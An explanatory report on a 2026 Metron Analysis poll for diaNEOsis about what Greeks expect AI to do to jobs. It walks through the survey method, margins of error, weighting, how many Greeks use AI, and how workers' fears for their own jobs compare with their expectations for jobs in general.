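# The 2026 diaNEOsis poll on what Greeks expect AI to do to jobs

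## What is the poll, and how was it carried out?

In October 2026 the Greek polling company Metron Analysis questioned 1,101 people in Greece about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. Three in four expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The research organisation diaNEOsis commissioned the poll and published the results in November. Regional news sites had reported them by 28 November, including Cretalive in *Καθημερινά χρησιμοποιούν οι Έλληνες την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). This was the third poll on AI that Metron Analysis had run for diaNEOsis that year. The share of the public using AI had risen from 65% in January to 69% in May.

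diaNEOsis (διαΝΕΟσις in Greek) is a civil non-profit company, a legal form open to Greek organisations that do not distribute profits. The businessman Dimitris Daskalopoulos founded it in the mid-2010s. Its long-running survey of Greek values, "What Greeks Believe", puts more than seventy questions to the public, and Metron Analysis has done the interviewing for that too. When Greek Reporter (2024) covered the edition of January 2024, diaNEOsis had been following Greek attitudes for almost a decade.

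Metron Analysis collects the answers, and its president and chief executive, Stratos Fanaras, helped interpret the January results on AI in *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("What Greeks believe about artificial intelligence"; Balampanidis, Fanaras and Apostolopoulou, 2026).

### The three waves of 2026

Pollsters call each round of a repeated survey a wave. The three waves on AI were nearly the same size but had different subjects.

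| Wave | Interviews | People | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8–13 January 2026 | 1,111 | General attitudes to AI |
| May | 4–9 May 2026 | 1,103 | Ethics and regulation |
| October | October 2026, exact dates unconfirmed | 1,101 | Work |

A few questions recur, such as whether the respondent has ever used AI, so their answers can be compared over time. The charts in diaNEOsis's *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη Β΄ Μέρος* (2026), which reports the results of the May wave, label the earlier figures "March 2026". That is the month diaNEOsis published them, but Metron Analysis did the interviews in January, so any change between the two waves happened over four months, not two.

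*Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε στο γραφείο* (Velidakis, 2026) reports that the October wave covered fears about jobs and pay, and differences between income groups. The wave's exact dates, age limit, balance of telephone and online interviews, weighting and main question wording are unconfirmed. The May method is the best available guide, since the same company did the work for the same client with almost the same sample size, and changed its method little between January and May. The description that follows is of the May method, which may differ from the one used in October.

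### How telephone and online interviews become one sample

In May, Metron Analysis interviewed people aged 17 and over, some by telephone and others online. This is a mixed-mode survey.

For the telephone part, a computer generated landline and mobile numbers at random. This technique, called random digit dialling, gives unlisted households a chance of selection too. Landlines made up 52% of the numbers and mobiles 48%, whereas in January *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported an even split. Thirty-two interviewers made the May calls under two supervisors, and the company listened in on 18% of the interviews as a check.

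For the online part, Metron Analysis chose people at random, within quotas, from a panel, which is a standing list of people who have already agreed to answer surveys. A quota is a target number of respondents of a given kind, say women aged 25 to 39. Once it is met, the company stops taking more of them.

The poll combined telephone interviews with an online panel because the two methods tend to miss different people. Telephone polls miss people who don't answer unknown numbers or have no time to talk, and landlines tilt the sample towards people who are older or often at home. An online panel misses people who are not online, as well as the far larger number who are online but never signed up to answer surveys. This gap matters more for AI than for most subjects, because someone who fills in online questionnaires as a hobby or for a small reward is probably more at ease with digital tools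 than a neighbour of the same age and sex.

People also answer differently online and by telephone. Some are franker online than they would be with an interviewer, and some will admit to a telephone interviewer that they have never tried something everyone is talking about. It is hard to judge how much any of this affected the May results, since diaNEOsis gives the proportion of landlines to mobiles but not of telephone to online interviews.

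Finally, after the interviews, Metron Analysis weighted the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the pooled sample matched the population by sex and age, region, and urban or rural residence. For example, if a group made up 20% of the population but only 10% of the interviews, each of its members would count double.

The May tables suggest that weighting changed the sample considerably. People aged 65 and over made up 28% of the weighted sample of 1,103, and 36.5% of them had used AI, which comes to about 113 people. Yet in the question on how often people use AI, diaNEOsis marks these older users as having fewer than 60 respondents. Students made up 4.4% of the weighted sample, or about 49 people, but have no such mark, which suggests that there were at least 60 of them. If the marks are right, each older user counted on average as nearly two people or more, and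 each student as less than one.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample will differ a little from the population, by luck. The margin of error is the range around a percentage that this luck could explain, usually at 95% confidence: if a pollster drew sample after sample in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

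margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of people who answered. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, where 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the centre.

For the headline result, p is 0.75 and n is 1,101:

1. p(1 − p) = 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
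2. 0.1875 / 1,101 ≈ 0.00017.
3. The square root of that is about 0.0131.
4. 1.96 × 0.0131 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

The range is therefore roughly 72% to 78%, too far from an even split for sampling error alone to explain the difference. The ±3% margin of error that diaNEOsis states for the May wave comes from the same formula at p = 0.5, where the margin is widest.

The margin is larger for part of a sample, because n is smaller. Suppose that the October sample included 550 workers (an illustrative number) and that 29% of them gave a certain answer. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71/550), or about 3.8 points, giving a range of 25% to 33%. In May, about 58% of the sample had work, which would be some 635 people out of 1,101. With 60 respondents and an even split, the margin is almost 13 points, and diaNEOsis begins to mark its figures as indicative only at this size.

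A change between two waves is subject to sampling error from both. Its standard error is the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is each wave's share and n its sample size. The share who had used AI was 65% in January (diaNEOsis, 2026, January brochure) and 69% in May (diaNEOsis, 2026, May brochure). The rise was 4.2 points before rounding, just above its margin of error of about 3.9 points. A change of two or three points between waves of this size could easily be due to sampling error alone.

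### What the margin does not cover

The margin of error formula assumes a simple random sample, which this poll did not use. Part of the sample came from an online panel of volunteers, whose chances of being selected are unknown, so the margin has no strict statistical basis for that part. Pollsters quote it by convention, and it is still useful as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Weighting widens the margin of error, because a result that depends heavily on a few people's answers is less stable than one that depends on everyone's equally. A common approximation, from the statistician Leslie Kish, replaces the number of interviews with an effective sample size: the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If older people are 14% of 1,101 respondents but 28% of the population, each of them gets a weight of 2 and everyone else gets about 0.84. The effective sample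 size is then about 947, and the margin of error on a result of 75% rises only from 2.6 to 2.8 points. Weighting on several characteristics at once usually widens it more.

Non-response is the more serious concern. People who refuse a survey may think differently from people of the same age, sex and region who accept it, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. diaNEOsis gives no response rate for the May survey.

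The May sample may have included too many highly educated people. In it, 55% had a university-level education and 18% had a master's degree or a doctorate. That looks high for a country with so many older people, and Metron Analysis did not weight for education. This could skew the results because AI use rises steeply with education. Among people with secondary schooling or less, 54% had tried AI, compared with 78% of graduates and 90% of those with a higher degree.

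As an illustration, if the true proportions were 60% with secondary schooling or less, 30% graduates and 10% with a higher degree, and answers within each group stayed the same, the share who had used AI would fall from 69% to 65%. That is a bigger shift than the stated margin. The share who thought AI's effects on people's lives "rather positive" would fall by less than two points, from 49% to 47%, because educated and less educated respondents gave more similar answers to that question. Too many graduates in the sample would therefore distort the figures on use more than those on opinions, including expectations about jobs. It is unknown whether the October sample had the same imbalance, or how far views on jobs varied with education.

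No formula accounts for the effect of the question's wording. "AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates" is a claim of net job loss. Someone can believe that AI will destroy a great many jobs and still reject the statement if they think that as many new ones will appear. Expecting job losses is also different from fearing them, although Euro2day's *Τρεις στους τέσσερις Έλληνες φοβούνται απώλειες θέσεων εργασίας από την AI* (2026) describes three in four Greeks as "fearing" job losses in its headline. The May wave did ask about worry, and 74% of those who had heard of AI were worried "a lot" or "very much" about the loss of jobs. The two results are almost the same number, but because the questions are different, they don't show that one opinion held steady from May to October.

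The choice of answers also affects the results. In May, Metron Analysis recorded "don't know" only when respondents volunteered it, and on many questions fewer than 1% did. People with no settled view will mostly pick one of the answers offered, so if the October question worked the same way, some of the three in four were guessing. A middle option, that gains and losses would cancel out, would also have drawn people away from both sides, but it is unconfirmed whether the October question had one.

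### Why the base of a percentage matters

Each percentage in a poll is a share of a particular group, called its base, which is often not the whole sample. Metron Analysis first asks whether people have heard of AI, and in May 4.4% had not. It asked the remaining 95.6% the later questions about AI's effects and risks. It asked only users, meaning anyone who said they had ever used AI, how often they use it.

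diaNEOsis itself slipped on this in the May results. The question on whether AI's effects on people's lives are positive carries two labels. In one place the base is the 95.6% who had heard of AI, in another the 69.2% who had used it. The table settles the matter, since it has a column for non-users, who could not have answered a question put to users alone. The arithmetic agrees. Among users 60.1% chose "rather positive", and among non-users who had heard of AI 19.3% did. Combining the two groups in proportion to their size gives 48.8%, exactly the published total. A journalist who trusted the wrong label would have reported that 49% of AI users see its effects as positive, and would have been 11 points too low.

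The October results can be misread in the same way. Euro2day reports that 59% expect AI to take over some or all of their duties, but that is a share of workers who have heard of AI, which leaves out pensioners, students, the unemployed and people who keep house. If about the same share of people were in work as in May, that 59% is roughly a third of all adults, so it cannot be compared with the three in four as though both described the Greek public.

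## How many Greeks use AI, and are users less worried?

By May 2026, about seven in ten adults in Greece had used AI at least once. Users worry less than non-users about AI's effect on jobs, but most still worry. In diaNEOsis's May report, 69% of users were worried "a lot" or "very much" about job losses, compared with 87% of people who had heard of AI but never used it.

### Has use risen?

Metron Analysis asked "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI)?" in both January and May. The share answering yes rose from 65.0% to 69.2%, just above the margin of error for the change. If the share of Greeks who had used AI had stayed the same, sampling error alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about one time in 28.

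This is decent evidence of a rise, but weighting makes it less certain. If weighting cut the effective size of each sample by 14%, as in the earlier illustration, the margin would grow from 3.9 to 4.2 points, the same size as the rise. The method also changed slightly between the waves. According to diaNEOsis's March report, the January wave had 555 telephone and 556 online interviews and was weighted only by sex and age. The May weighting added region and urban or rural residence. If a larger proportion of the May interviews were online, that alone could have pushed the share up.

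Use rose by 4.3 points among both men and women. Neither increase is large enough to be convincing alone, but seeing it in two separate groups of respondents makes a real rise more likely. Awareness of AI barely changed over the same months, with 80.1% saying they knew what it was in January and 80.8% in May. The share who had heard of AI without using it fell from 30% to 26%. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from people who already knew about AI and then tried it.

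The October share for all adults is unconfirmed, so the series currently ends in May. With 1,101 interviews, chance could not easily explain a rise from January's share to 69% or more in October. The October share would have to reach about 73% to show a further rise since May.

Cretalive reports that in October nearly nine in ten workers had tried AI. That figure covers only workers, so it doesn't show that use among all adults had jumped since May. Suppose, for example, that 88% of workers had tried AI and that 58% of adults were in work, as in May. Workers who had tried AI would then make up 51% of all adults. If 43% of other adults had also tried it, the national share would be 69%, the same as in May. If 55% had, it would be 74%.

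### Trying AI and using it regularly

Anyone who has ever used AI counts as a user in the poll, whether they asked ChatGPT for a recipe once or are a programmer who works with AI all day.

In May, Metron Analysis asked AI users how often they used it. Daily use was reported by 37.3%, use a few times a week by 50.7%, and less frequent use by 12.1%. That means about 26% of all adults use AI daily and another 35% use it a few times a week. So most people who have tried AI have kept using it, but daily users are a minority of the public. Cretalive's November headline that Greeks use AI daily goes well beyond the figure on workers who had tried it.

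In May, 73.9% of AI users used only free applications, 20.6% combined free and paid ones, and 5.2% used only paid ones, so about 18% of all adults had some kind of subscription. diaNEOsis treats paying as a sign of systematic and perhaps professional use. This is plausible, although people using an employer's licence might not think of it as a subscription.

The January wave asked users what they used AI for, and they could give several answers:

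| Purpose | Share of users, January |
|---|---|
| Information and news | 64.8% |
| Learning and education | 64.1% |
| Work | 52.0% |
| Technical help and repairs | 45.7% |
| Entertainment | 37.0% |
| Personal support and development | 31.2% |
| Health | 31.1% |
| Psychological help | 10.9% |
| Companionship | 6.1% |

Use for work was most common at ages 40 to 54, among highly educated people and in Attica, the region around Athens. About 34% of all adults used AI for work. If nearly all of them had jobs, and 58% of adults were in work, then somewhat under six in ten workers were using AI for work at the start of the year. This rough figure combines two waves, but it is far below "nearly nine in ten". Many of the workers who have tried AI may have done so at home, for reasons unrelated to their job.

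Even asking whether people use AI "for work" doesn't measure how often they use it. *ΕΚΤ: Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη βοηθά στη δουλειά, αλλά η ανασφάλεια μένει* (Newpost, 2026) reports on a European Central Bank survey that did ask about frequency and found that 44% of workers in the euro area used AI at least once a week. *Έρευνα MARC* (The Paper, 2026) reports that a Greek poll by the company MARC put use at work at 82%. The gap between these figures is a reason to check each question's wording before comparing countries.

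ChatGPT was the most popular tool in January, with 75.4% of users saying they used it very or fairly often. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, came next at 35.5%. People can read these summaries without having chosen to use AI, which makes it less clear who counts as a user, and some of them will have told the interviewer that they had never used it.

### Who uses it

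Age divides Greeks far more than sex does.

| Group | Had used AI, January | Had used AI, May |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70.5% | 74.8% |
| Women | 59.8% | 64.1% |
| Aged 17–24 | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 34.0% | 36.5% |
| Master's degree or doctorate | 89.4% | 90.2% |

In both waves, the gap in AI use was 10.7 points between men and women and over 50 points between the youngest and oldest age groups. Daily use also falls sharply with age. In May, 54.2% of users aged 17 to 24 used AI every day, which is half of everyone that age. Among users aged 65 and over, 17.2% did, or about 6% of everyone that age, though this is based on fewer than 60 respondents.

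AI use also varied with income. In January, 55.2% of people with an income under €1,000 had used AI, compared with 85.1% of those with more than €3,000. Iraklis Vogiatzis, a sociologist at the Hellenic Open University, highlights this gap in an analysis that diaNEOsis published with the January results, *Οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Vogiatzis, 2026). Price is unlikely to be the main reason, since three-quarters of users pay nothing. People on low incomes are also more often old, less educated or out of work, and the published figures don't separate the effects of these factors from the effect of income.

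Official statistics also show high AI use among young Greeks. Vogiatzis cites Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which reported in February 2026 that 83.5% of Greeks aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images and similar content. This was the highest share in the EU, where the average for that age group was 63.8%.

diaNEOsis's figures for nearly the same age group are higher, at 87.4% and 92.9%, for several likely reasons. Eurostat's question was narrower, since it covered only generative AI, and its surveys of internet use normally count only the past three months, while diaNEOsis counts anyone who has ever used any kind of AI. Eurostat's data are also older. Chance could account for part of the difference as well. If about 100 people in the January sample were aged 17 to 24, the margin of error on their 87.4% was more than six points, which is enough to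 cover the gap with Eurostat. The May figure is harder to explain that way.

Greece's first place in AI use among the young is weak evidence of how widely the country as a whole uses AI, because Greece has many people over 65, and nearly two-thirds of them had never used it as of May.

### Why some people had not tried it

In January, Metron Analysis asked people who had heard of AI but never used it to explain why, choosing up to three reasons. Almost half, 48.6%, chose "I want to stay 'human'". No other reason came close:

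- 25.8% saw no personal benefit.
- 25.3% said they lacked the technical knowledge or skills.
- 24.1% did not trust AI platforms.
- 20.8% thought it would limit their creativity and critical thinking.
- 20.4% worried about their personal data.
- 18.6% did not trust the answers.

Only 1.4% blamed a lack of internet access.

These people made up 30% of the sample, so those who wanted to stay "human" were about 15% of all adults. It is hard to know how seriously to take this answer, because it was one of the options offered, it is vague, and it is more flattering than "I don't know how". diaNEOsis interprets it as scepticism about machines intruding too far into human life. Vogiatzis links it to a fear of machines dominating people that goes back to *Frankenstein*, and argues that this fear has always drawn on real experience, such as the effect of machinery on work in the first industrial revolutions.

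None of the published reasons for not using AI was about jobs. Someone who avoided AI because it might put people out of work could only have chosen "other" (3%) or "ethical reasons" (7.9%), so the question can't show whether concern about jobs keeps people away from AI.

### What users and non-users think

Users have a better opinion of AI than non-users on almost everything diaNEOsis asked about. In the comparison below, non-users are people who had heard of AI but never used it.

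| View | Wave | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel interest | January | 67.9% | 26.4% |
| Feel wary or suspicious | January | 36.8% | 65.3% |
| Feel fear | January | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Expect a positive effect on labour productivity | January | 74.5% | 50.6% |
| Expect a positive effect on jobs | January | 30.9% | 22.7% |
| See effects on people's lives as rather positive | May | 60.1% | 19.3% |
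| See effects on people's lives as rather negative | May | 11.8% | 41.1% |
| Worry a lot or very much about job losses | May | 69.4% | 86.8% |
| Think the risks are uncontrollable | May | 42.7% | 62.6% |

Taking both groups together, 49% in May thought the effects on people's lives rather positive, 20% rather negative, and 31% neutral.

Users and non-users come closest to agreeing on jobs. The share expecting a positive effect on productivity was 24 points higher among users, but for jobs the gap was only eight points, and fewer than a third of users expected a positive effect. People who have seen AI speed up their own work have apparently not concluded that it will be good for employment. The two views are consistent, because a tool that lets four people do the work of five raises productivity but may leave the fifth person without a job.

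Worry about job losses differs more between users and non-users, by 17 points, with a margin of error of about five. But the gap is similar for worries unrelated to work, at 18 points for misinformation and 16 for the manipulation of people's choices. Non-users seem to be warier of AI in general, not especially anxious about jobs. Users still made up about two-thirds of those worried about job losses in May, because they are the larger group.

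Few users saw AI as a personal rival. In January, Metron Analysis asked them how they would describe AI if it were a person, allowing two answers. About 58% said "assistant", while 4.1% said "replacement" and 2.6% said "competitor". But 88.5% of users in the same wave wanted restrictions on AI, only slightly fewer than the 94.3% of non-users who did.

### Vogiatzis and the "panic cycle"

One explanation for this mixture of use and worry is that it is a phase. In 2018 the economist Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, described a "technology panic cycle" to a California state commission that was examining AI's effect on work. The cycle, as Vogiatzis sets it out, has four stages. At first the public trusts a new technology and imagines it will make the world better. Then the technology comes into use, change seems to be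 coming fast, and concern climbs to what Atkinson calls the "height of hysteria". In the third stage people learn about the technology from their own experience instead of other people's predictions, and the fear subsides. Finally society treats the technology as ordinary.

Vogiatzis doubts that simple ignorance can explain Greek worries about AI and jobs, because 65% of the sample had already used AI by January. If ignorance were the explanation, the worries should fade as more people use AI, and the government's task would mainly be to inform the public. Vogiatzis sees no paradox in people using a technology while being apprehensive about it. The analysis describes respondents' answers as part of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the sociology of science for a group's shared hopes, fears and beliefs about the place of a technology in society.

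On this reading, the worries come from what people already know. Many Greeks have insecure work, and Vogiatzis points to research on incomes falling behind productivity. In January, 16.6% of women reported fear of AI, compared with 7.1% of men. Vogiatzis relates this to recruitment software accused of discriminating against women and to AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into pornography. Fear was also more common in the lower-middle and lower classes (17.6%) than in the middle class (9.7%).

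Vogiatzis's argument holds up better for people who use AI than for those who never have. More than a third of users still felt wary, and most still worried about jobs. But fear was three times as common among people who had never used AI, which fits Atkinson's cycle, and the fact that 65% had used it doesn't show that inexperience plays no part in the fear of the other 35%. The cycle is a claim about how opinion changes over years, so a single poll can't confirm or refute it.

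### Does using AI calm people?

diaNEOsis's May report says that even slight contact with AI makes people more receptive to it. Its figures don't establish that. They show that users are more receptive, which could also be because receptive people are readier to try AI, or because some third factor, such as age or education, affects both.

There is some direct evidence that people's opinions of AI affect whether they use it. Some non-users say they stay away because they want to remain "human" or don't trust the platforms. People don't always know their own motives, but it would be odd to ignore these answers completely.

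The published figures allow a partial check of the third factor. Women use AI less and fear it more, so sex might explain why non-users are more fearful. In January, women were about 47% of users and 59% of non-users. If fear depended on sex alone, at 16.6% for women and 7.1% for men, it would have been 11.6% among users and 12.7% among non-users. That gap is about one point, while the actual gap was 16 points.

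A similar check works for age, using interest in AI instead of fear. In January, 64.5% of people aged 17 to 24 felt interest, and the share fell with age to 45.2% among those 65 and over. If only age mattered, the gap in interest between users and non-users could not exceed the 19 points between the youngest and oldest, but it was over 41 points. So neither sex nor age alone can explain the differences between users and non-users. Several characteristics together could explain more, particularly if they include education. Testing this would require using the individual answers to compare users and non-users of the same age, sex and schooling.

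Metron Analysis draws a new sample for each wave, so more waves of the same kind can't show whether a particular person became less worried after trying AI. They can show whether the proportion of users, or of worried people, has changed in the population. Comparing users in one wave with users in the next wouldn't show whether individuals became calmer either, because the membership of the group changes.

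The share of people who are fearful can rise among both AI users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. Among 1,000 people who have heard of AI, divided as in January, 684 would be users, 49 of them fearful, and 316 would be non-users, 72 of them fearful. If 40 of the non-users, only four of them fearful, then tried AI, the fearful share of users would rise from 7.1% to 7.3%, because the newcomers are a little more fearful than existing users. Among non-users it would rise from 22.8% to 24.6%, because the people who left were less fearful than those who stayed, though the same 121 people would be fearful overall.

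The figure for the whole public avoids this problem, but only if the question stays the same. diaNEOsis asked about fear in January and about worry over job losses in May, so the two results don't form a trend. To learn whether using AI makes people less worried, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after they started using it, or give a randomly chosen group access and compare them with the rest.

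Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened, and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic about its effect on jobs. Greek opinion may develop differently, but rising use alone is not a reason to expect Greeks to worry less about jobs.

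## What do Greeks expect AI to do to jobs, including their own?

Most Greeks expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers don't fear for their own. In October 2026, three in four people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Euro2day reports that 59% of workers who had heard of AI expected it to take over some or all of their duties, and that 29% feared their job would disappear within five years.

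### Jobs in general

The remaining quarter expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, expected no change or didn't know, but the split between these groups is unconfirmed. Even if all of them expected a net gain, people expecting a net loss would outnumber them by three to one.

It is also unclear whether the three in four are a share of all adults or only of those who had heard of AI. Euro2day's headline refers to "Greeks", but in May Metron Analysis asked only the 95.6% who had heard of AI about its effects. If it did the same in October, 75% of that group would be about 72% of all adults.

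The result shows the direction of the change people expect, but not its size or timing. Someone who thinks Greece will end up with 10,000 fewer jobs gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment. A respondent could also have been thinking of the next two years or of their grandchildren's working lives.

Breakdowns of this answer by age, sex, education, income and employment are unconfirmed. The total does set a minimum for large groups, though. About 58% of the May sample had work. Suppose that the October sample was similar and that every single person without work expected a net loss. They would account for 42 of the 75 percentage points, and the other 33 would have to come from workers. That is 57% of workers, and the true share is probably higher, since it is very unlikely that everyone else agreed. The same calculation works for other groups:

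| Group | Share of the May sample | Lowest possible share expecting net job loss in October |
|---|---|---|
| People who have used AI | 69% | 64% |
| Workers | 58% | 57% |
| People aged 65 and over | 28% | 11% |

Even if sampling error had inflated the total and the true figure were 72%, the minimum would still be just over 59% for AI users and 52% for workers. So most workers and most people who have tried AI expect net job loss. The method is of little use for smaller groups. We can learn almost nothing about older people's views from their minimum of 11%, and the minimum is zero for any group that makes up less than a quarter of the sample.

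### What the earlier waves asked

In January, Metron Analysis asked whether AI would have a positive effect on jobs. Among those who had heard of AI, 28% expected one, a figure that combines diaNEOsis's separate results for users and non-users. In October, at most a quarter expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The two figures are close, but they can't be compared as a trend, because a positive effect on jobs can mean better jobs as well as more of them. A nurse who hopes AI will take over the paperwork could have answered "positive" in January and still expected fewer jobs overall in October.

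The May figure, 74% worried about job losses, doesn't belong in a trend either, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely people think it is. In October, respondents said what they thought would happen, so their answers are closer to a forecast than the May ones.

The January results give some idea of why people might expect a net loss. With answers combined in the same way, 67% expected AI to have a positive effect on labour productivity (the amount produced per worker or per hour). Only 28% expected a positive effect on jobs, so at least 39% must have expected AI to be good for productivity but not for jobs.

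That combination makes sense if people think the amount of work is more or less fixed. If each worker produces 25% more and total output stays the same, employers need 20% fewer workers. If output also grows by 25%, they need as many as before. Someone who expects a net loss is therefore implicitly assuming that demand won't grow fast enough to offset the labour saved, and that new kinds of work won't fill the gap. diaNEOsis is not known to have asked people for their reasons, so this is only a plausible explanation.

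### Workers' own duties

The 59% combines workers who expected AI to take over some of their duties with those who expected it to take over all of them. How many gave each answer is unconfirmed. The difference matters because the 59% would include both a lawyer who expects AI to summarise documents and a translator who expects it to do all of their work.

Economists call it displacement when AI does work that people were paid to do, so that fewer of them are needed, and augmentation when AI helps people with their work and the job remains. Losing some duties can lead to either. Suppose ten payroll clerks each spend 30% of their time on data entry, and AI takes over all of it. The remaining work would occupy seven people, so the employer could cut three jobs. It could also keep all ten clerks if the office took on about 43% more of the remaining work, or if they used the freed time for checks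 that nobody had time for before. The clerks would expect AI to do the same thing in both cases, but the effect on their jobs would depend on the employer and its customers.

So the 59% is best read as the share of workers who think AI can do part of their job and that their employer will let it. It doesn't show how many of them would mind, and there are some duties people would gladly hand over.

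About 600 workers answered, so the margin of error on the 59% is about four points, and even the low end is a majority. The other 41% presumably include people who expected AI to take none of their duties and people who didn't know.

### Fear of losing one's own job

Euro2day does not say which group the 29% refers to. It is probably workers who had heard of AI, because the figure concerns people's own jobs and comes straight after one for that group. If it refers to a different group, the result would change considerably. The table is based on the assumptions that 58% of adults were in work and, for simplicity, that all workers had heard of AI.

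| If the 29% is a share of… | Share of workers who fear for their job | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who had heard of AI | 29% | 17% |
| Workers who expected to lose duties | 17% | 10% |
| All adults | 50% | 29% |

The last reading is hard to believe because it would mean that half of all workers feared their job was about to disappear, when only 59% expected AI to take over any of their duties. The middle reading is possible if Metron Analysis asked the question only of people who had just said that AI would take over duties. From here on, this report treats the 29% as a share of workers who had heard of AI.

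On that reading, most workers did not report this fear, but the 29% who did are still a lot of people. If 29% of jobs did disappear over five years at a steady rate, about 6.6% of the remaining jobs would be lost each year.

The 29% figure probably isn't a forecast, because people can fear something they think is unlikely. If the 29% each put their chance of losing their job at one in four, and everyone else put theirs at one in fifty, together they would be predicting the loss of about 9% of jobs. The question also may not have mentioned fear, since Euro2day's headline uses that word loosely for the three in four too.

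The Greek verb that Euro2day uses means "to be abolished" and refers to the position, which is different from the worker losing their job. An employer can abolish a position and move the worker to another one, or keep the position and give it to someone who is better at using AI. A worker who feared being replaced by a younger colleague with better skills might therefore have truthfully said no.

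### Pay and income

According to Velidakis, the October wave also covered pay and how answers differed by income. The figures are unconfirmed, and so is whether more people expected AI to raise or lower pay.

The answers on duties and job loss are a poor guide to pay. AI could make workers more productive and so worth more to their employers. It could also make a job easier to learn, so that more people could do it and employers could pay less. In the second case, a worker would keep the job but earn less, which neither the 59% nor the 29% would necessarily reflect. People who expect a net loss of jobs have a further reason to expect lower pay, since those who lose their jobs would compete for the remaining ones.

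It isn't obvious which income groups should be more worried. In January, people on low incomes were much less likely to have used AI, and people who haven't used it are generally warier of it. But the tasks today's AI does best, such as writing, analysis and programming, are more common in well-paid office work than in cleaning or construction. Workers on high incomes might therefore be more likely to expect AI to take over some of their duties but less likely to fear for their jobs, because they have more savings and better prospects elsewhere. A single comparison of worry by income would not separate that expectation from that fear.

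A difference between income groups also has to be fairly large to mean much. If two income groups had 100 workers each and about 29% of both feared for their jobs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 13 points. In questions put to all adults, age and employment could also explain part of any difference, as they could with AI use.

### How the three figures fit together

Net job losses and lost duties can both be widespread while fairly few workers lose their own jobs, as an example with 100 workers shows. The 59 in the example is from the poll, and the other numbers are made up.

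1. AI takes over some duties of 59 workers and none of the other 41's.
2. The 59 had spent a fifth of their time on those duties, on average, so AI has freed about 12 full-time jobs' worth of work.
3. Employers use half of that time to produce more or to do things better. They turn the other half into savings and abolish six jobs.
4. AI also creates two new jobs, such as checking its output or maintaining the systems.
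5. The number of jobs falls from 100 to 96.

Everyone who predicted a net loss was right. So were the 59 who expected to lose duties, and all but at most six of the people who expected to keep their jobs. If two of those six jobs belonged to people who were about to retire, and the employer didn't replace them, only four people were put out of work.

If 29 of the 100 had feared for their jobs, and all six abolished jobs were theirs, the fear would not have come true for 23 of them. It would still have been reasonable, because about one in five of them would have lost their job, and most people would worry about odds like that.

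For all 29 jobs to disappear, AI would have to free far more time. If output didn't grow, AI would have to take over about half of the working time of the 59, and employers would have to cut jobs in proportion to every hour saved. That would be extreme, but the poll can't rule it out.

### Do people think it will happen to someone else?

A well-known psychological explanation for why people expect worse for others than for themselves is that they underestimate their own risks. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Neil Weinstein (1980) asked 258 American college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones, including being fired from a job, which can't be true of the group as a whole.

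The news may widen the gap. *The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk* (Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook, 1984) found that media reports tend to change people's views of how serious a risk is for society more than their views of their own risk. A Greek waiter who reads about layoffs at American software companies may well conclude that AI is destroying jobs without feeling any less secure in their own job.

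Earlier research on automation found a similar pattern. In *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation*, Aaron Smith (2016) of the Pew Research Center reported that 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80% of workers expected their own job or profession to still exist in its current form by then, which is hard to reconcile with the first expectation.

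In the Greek results, the 75% is the share of people who expect job losses, not the share of jobs they expect to disappear, so the 46-point gap between it and the 29% can't be read in the same way, as a measure of how much people are fooling themselves. If 100 workers all believed that six of their 100 jobs would go, and each put their own chance of losing their job at 6%, then all of them would expect job losses and none would expect to lose their own job, even though nobody was biased.

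If each of them put their own chance at 2% instead, the group would be too optimistic, because their personal chances would add up to two lost jobs although they all predicted six. Both groups could give the same answers to the October questions, so the poll can't distinguish between them.

The simpler explanation, that most people can correctly expect to keep their jobs while total employment falls, is therefore enough to account for the gap. The 75% included people who don't work, but the explanation also holds for workers alone. If at least 57% of workers expected a net loss of jobs and 29% feared for their own job, then at least 28% expected a net loss without fearing for their own job.

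Most Greek workers expected AI to take over at least some of their duties, so they also didn't treat themselves as exceptions the way Smith's respondents did. They may still have been optimistic that losing duties wouldn't mean losing their jobs, and Weinstein's result makes some optimism likely, but that optimism isn't needed to explain these figures.

The questions' time frames may also matter. The question about people's own jobs covered five years, while the one about jobs in general may have had no limit. A 60-year-old accountant could reasonably expect AI to eliminate most accounting jobs eventually, but not before they retire.

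If there is a bias, it could also be that workers are roughly right about their own jobs and too pessimistic about other people's. They know their own work in detail, including the parts that never appear in a job description, but they know most other jobs only from outside.

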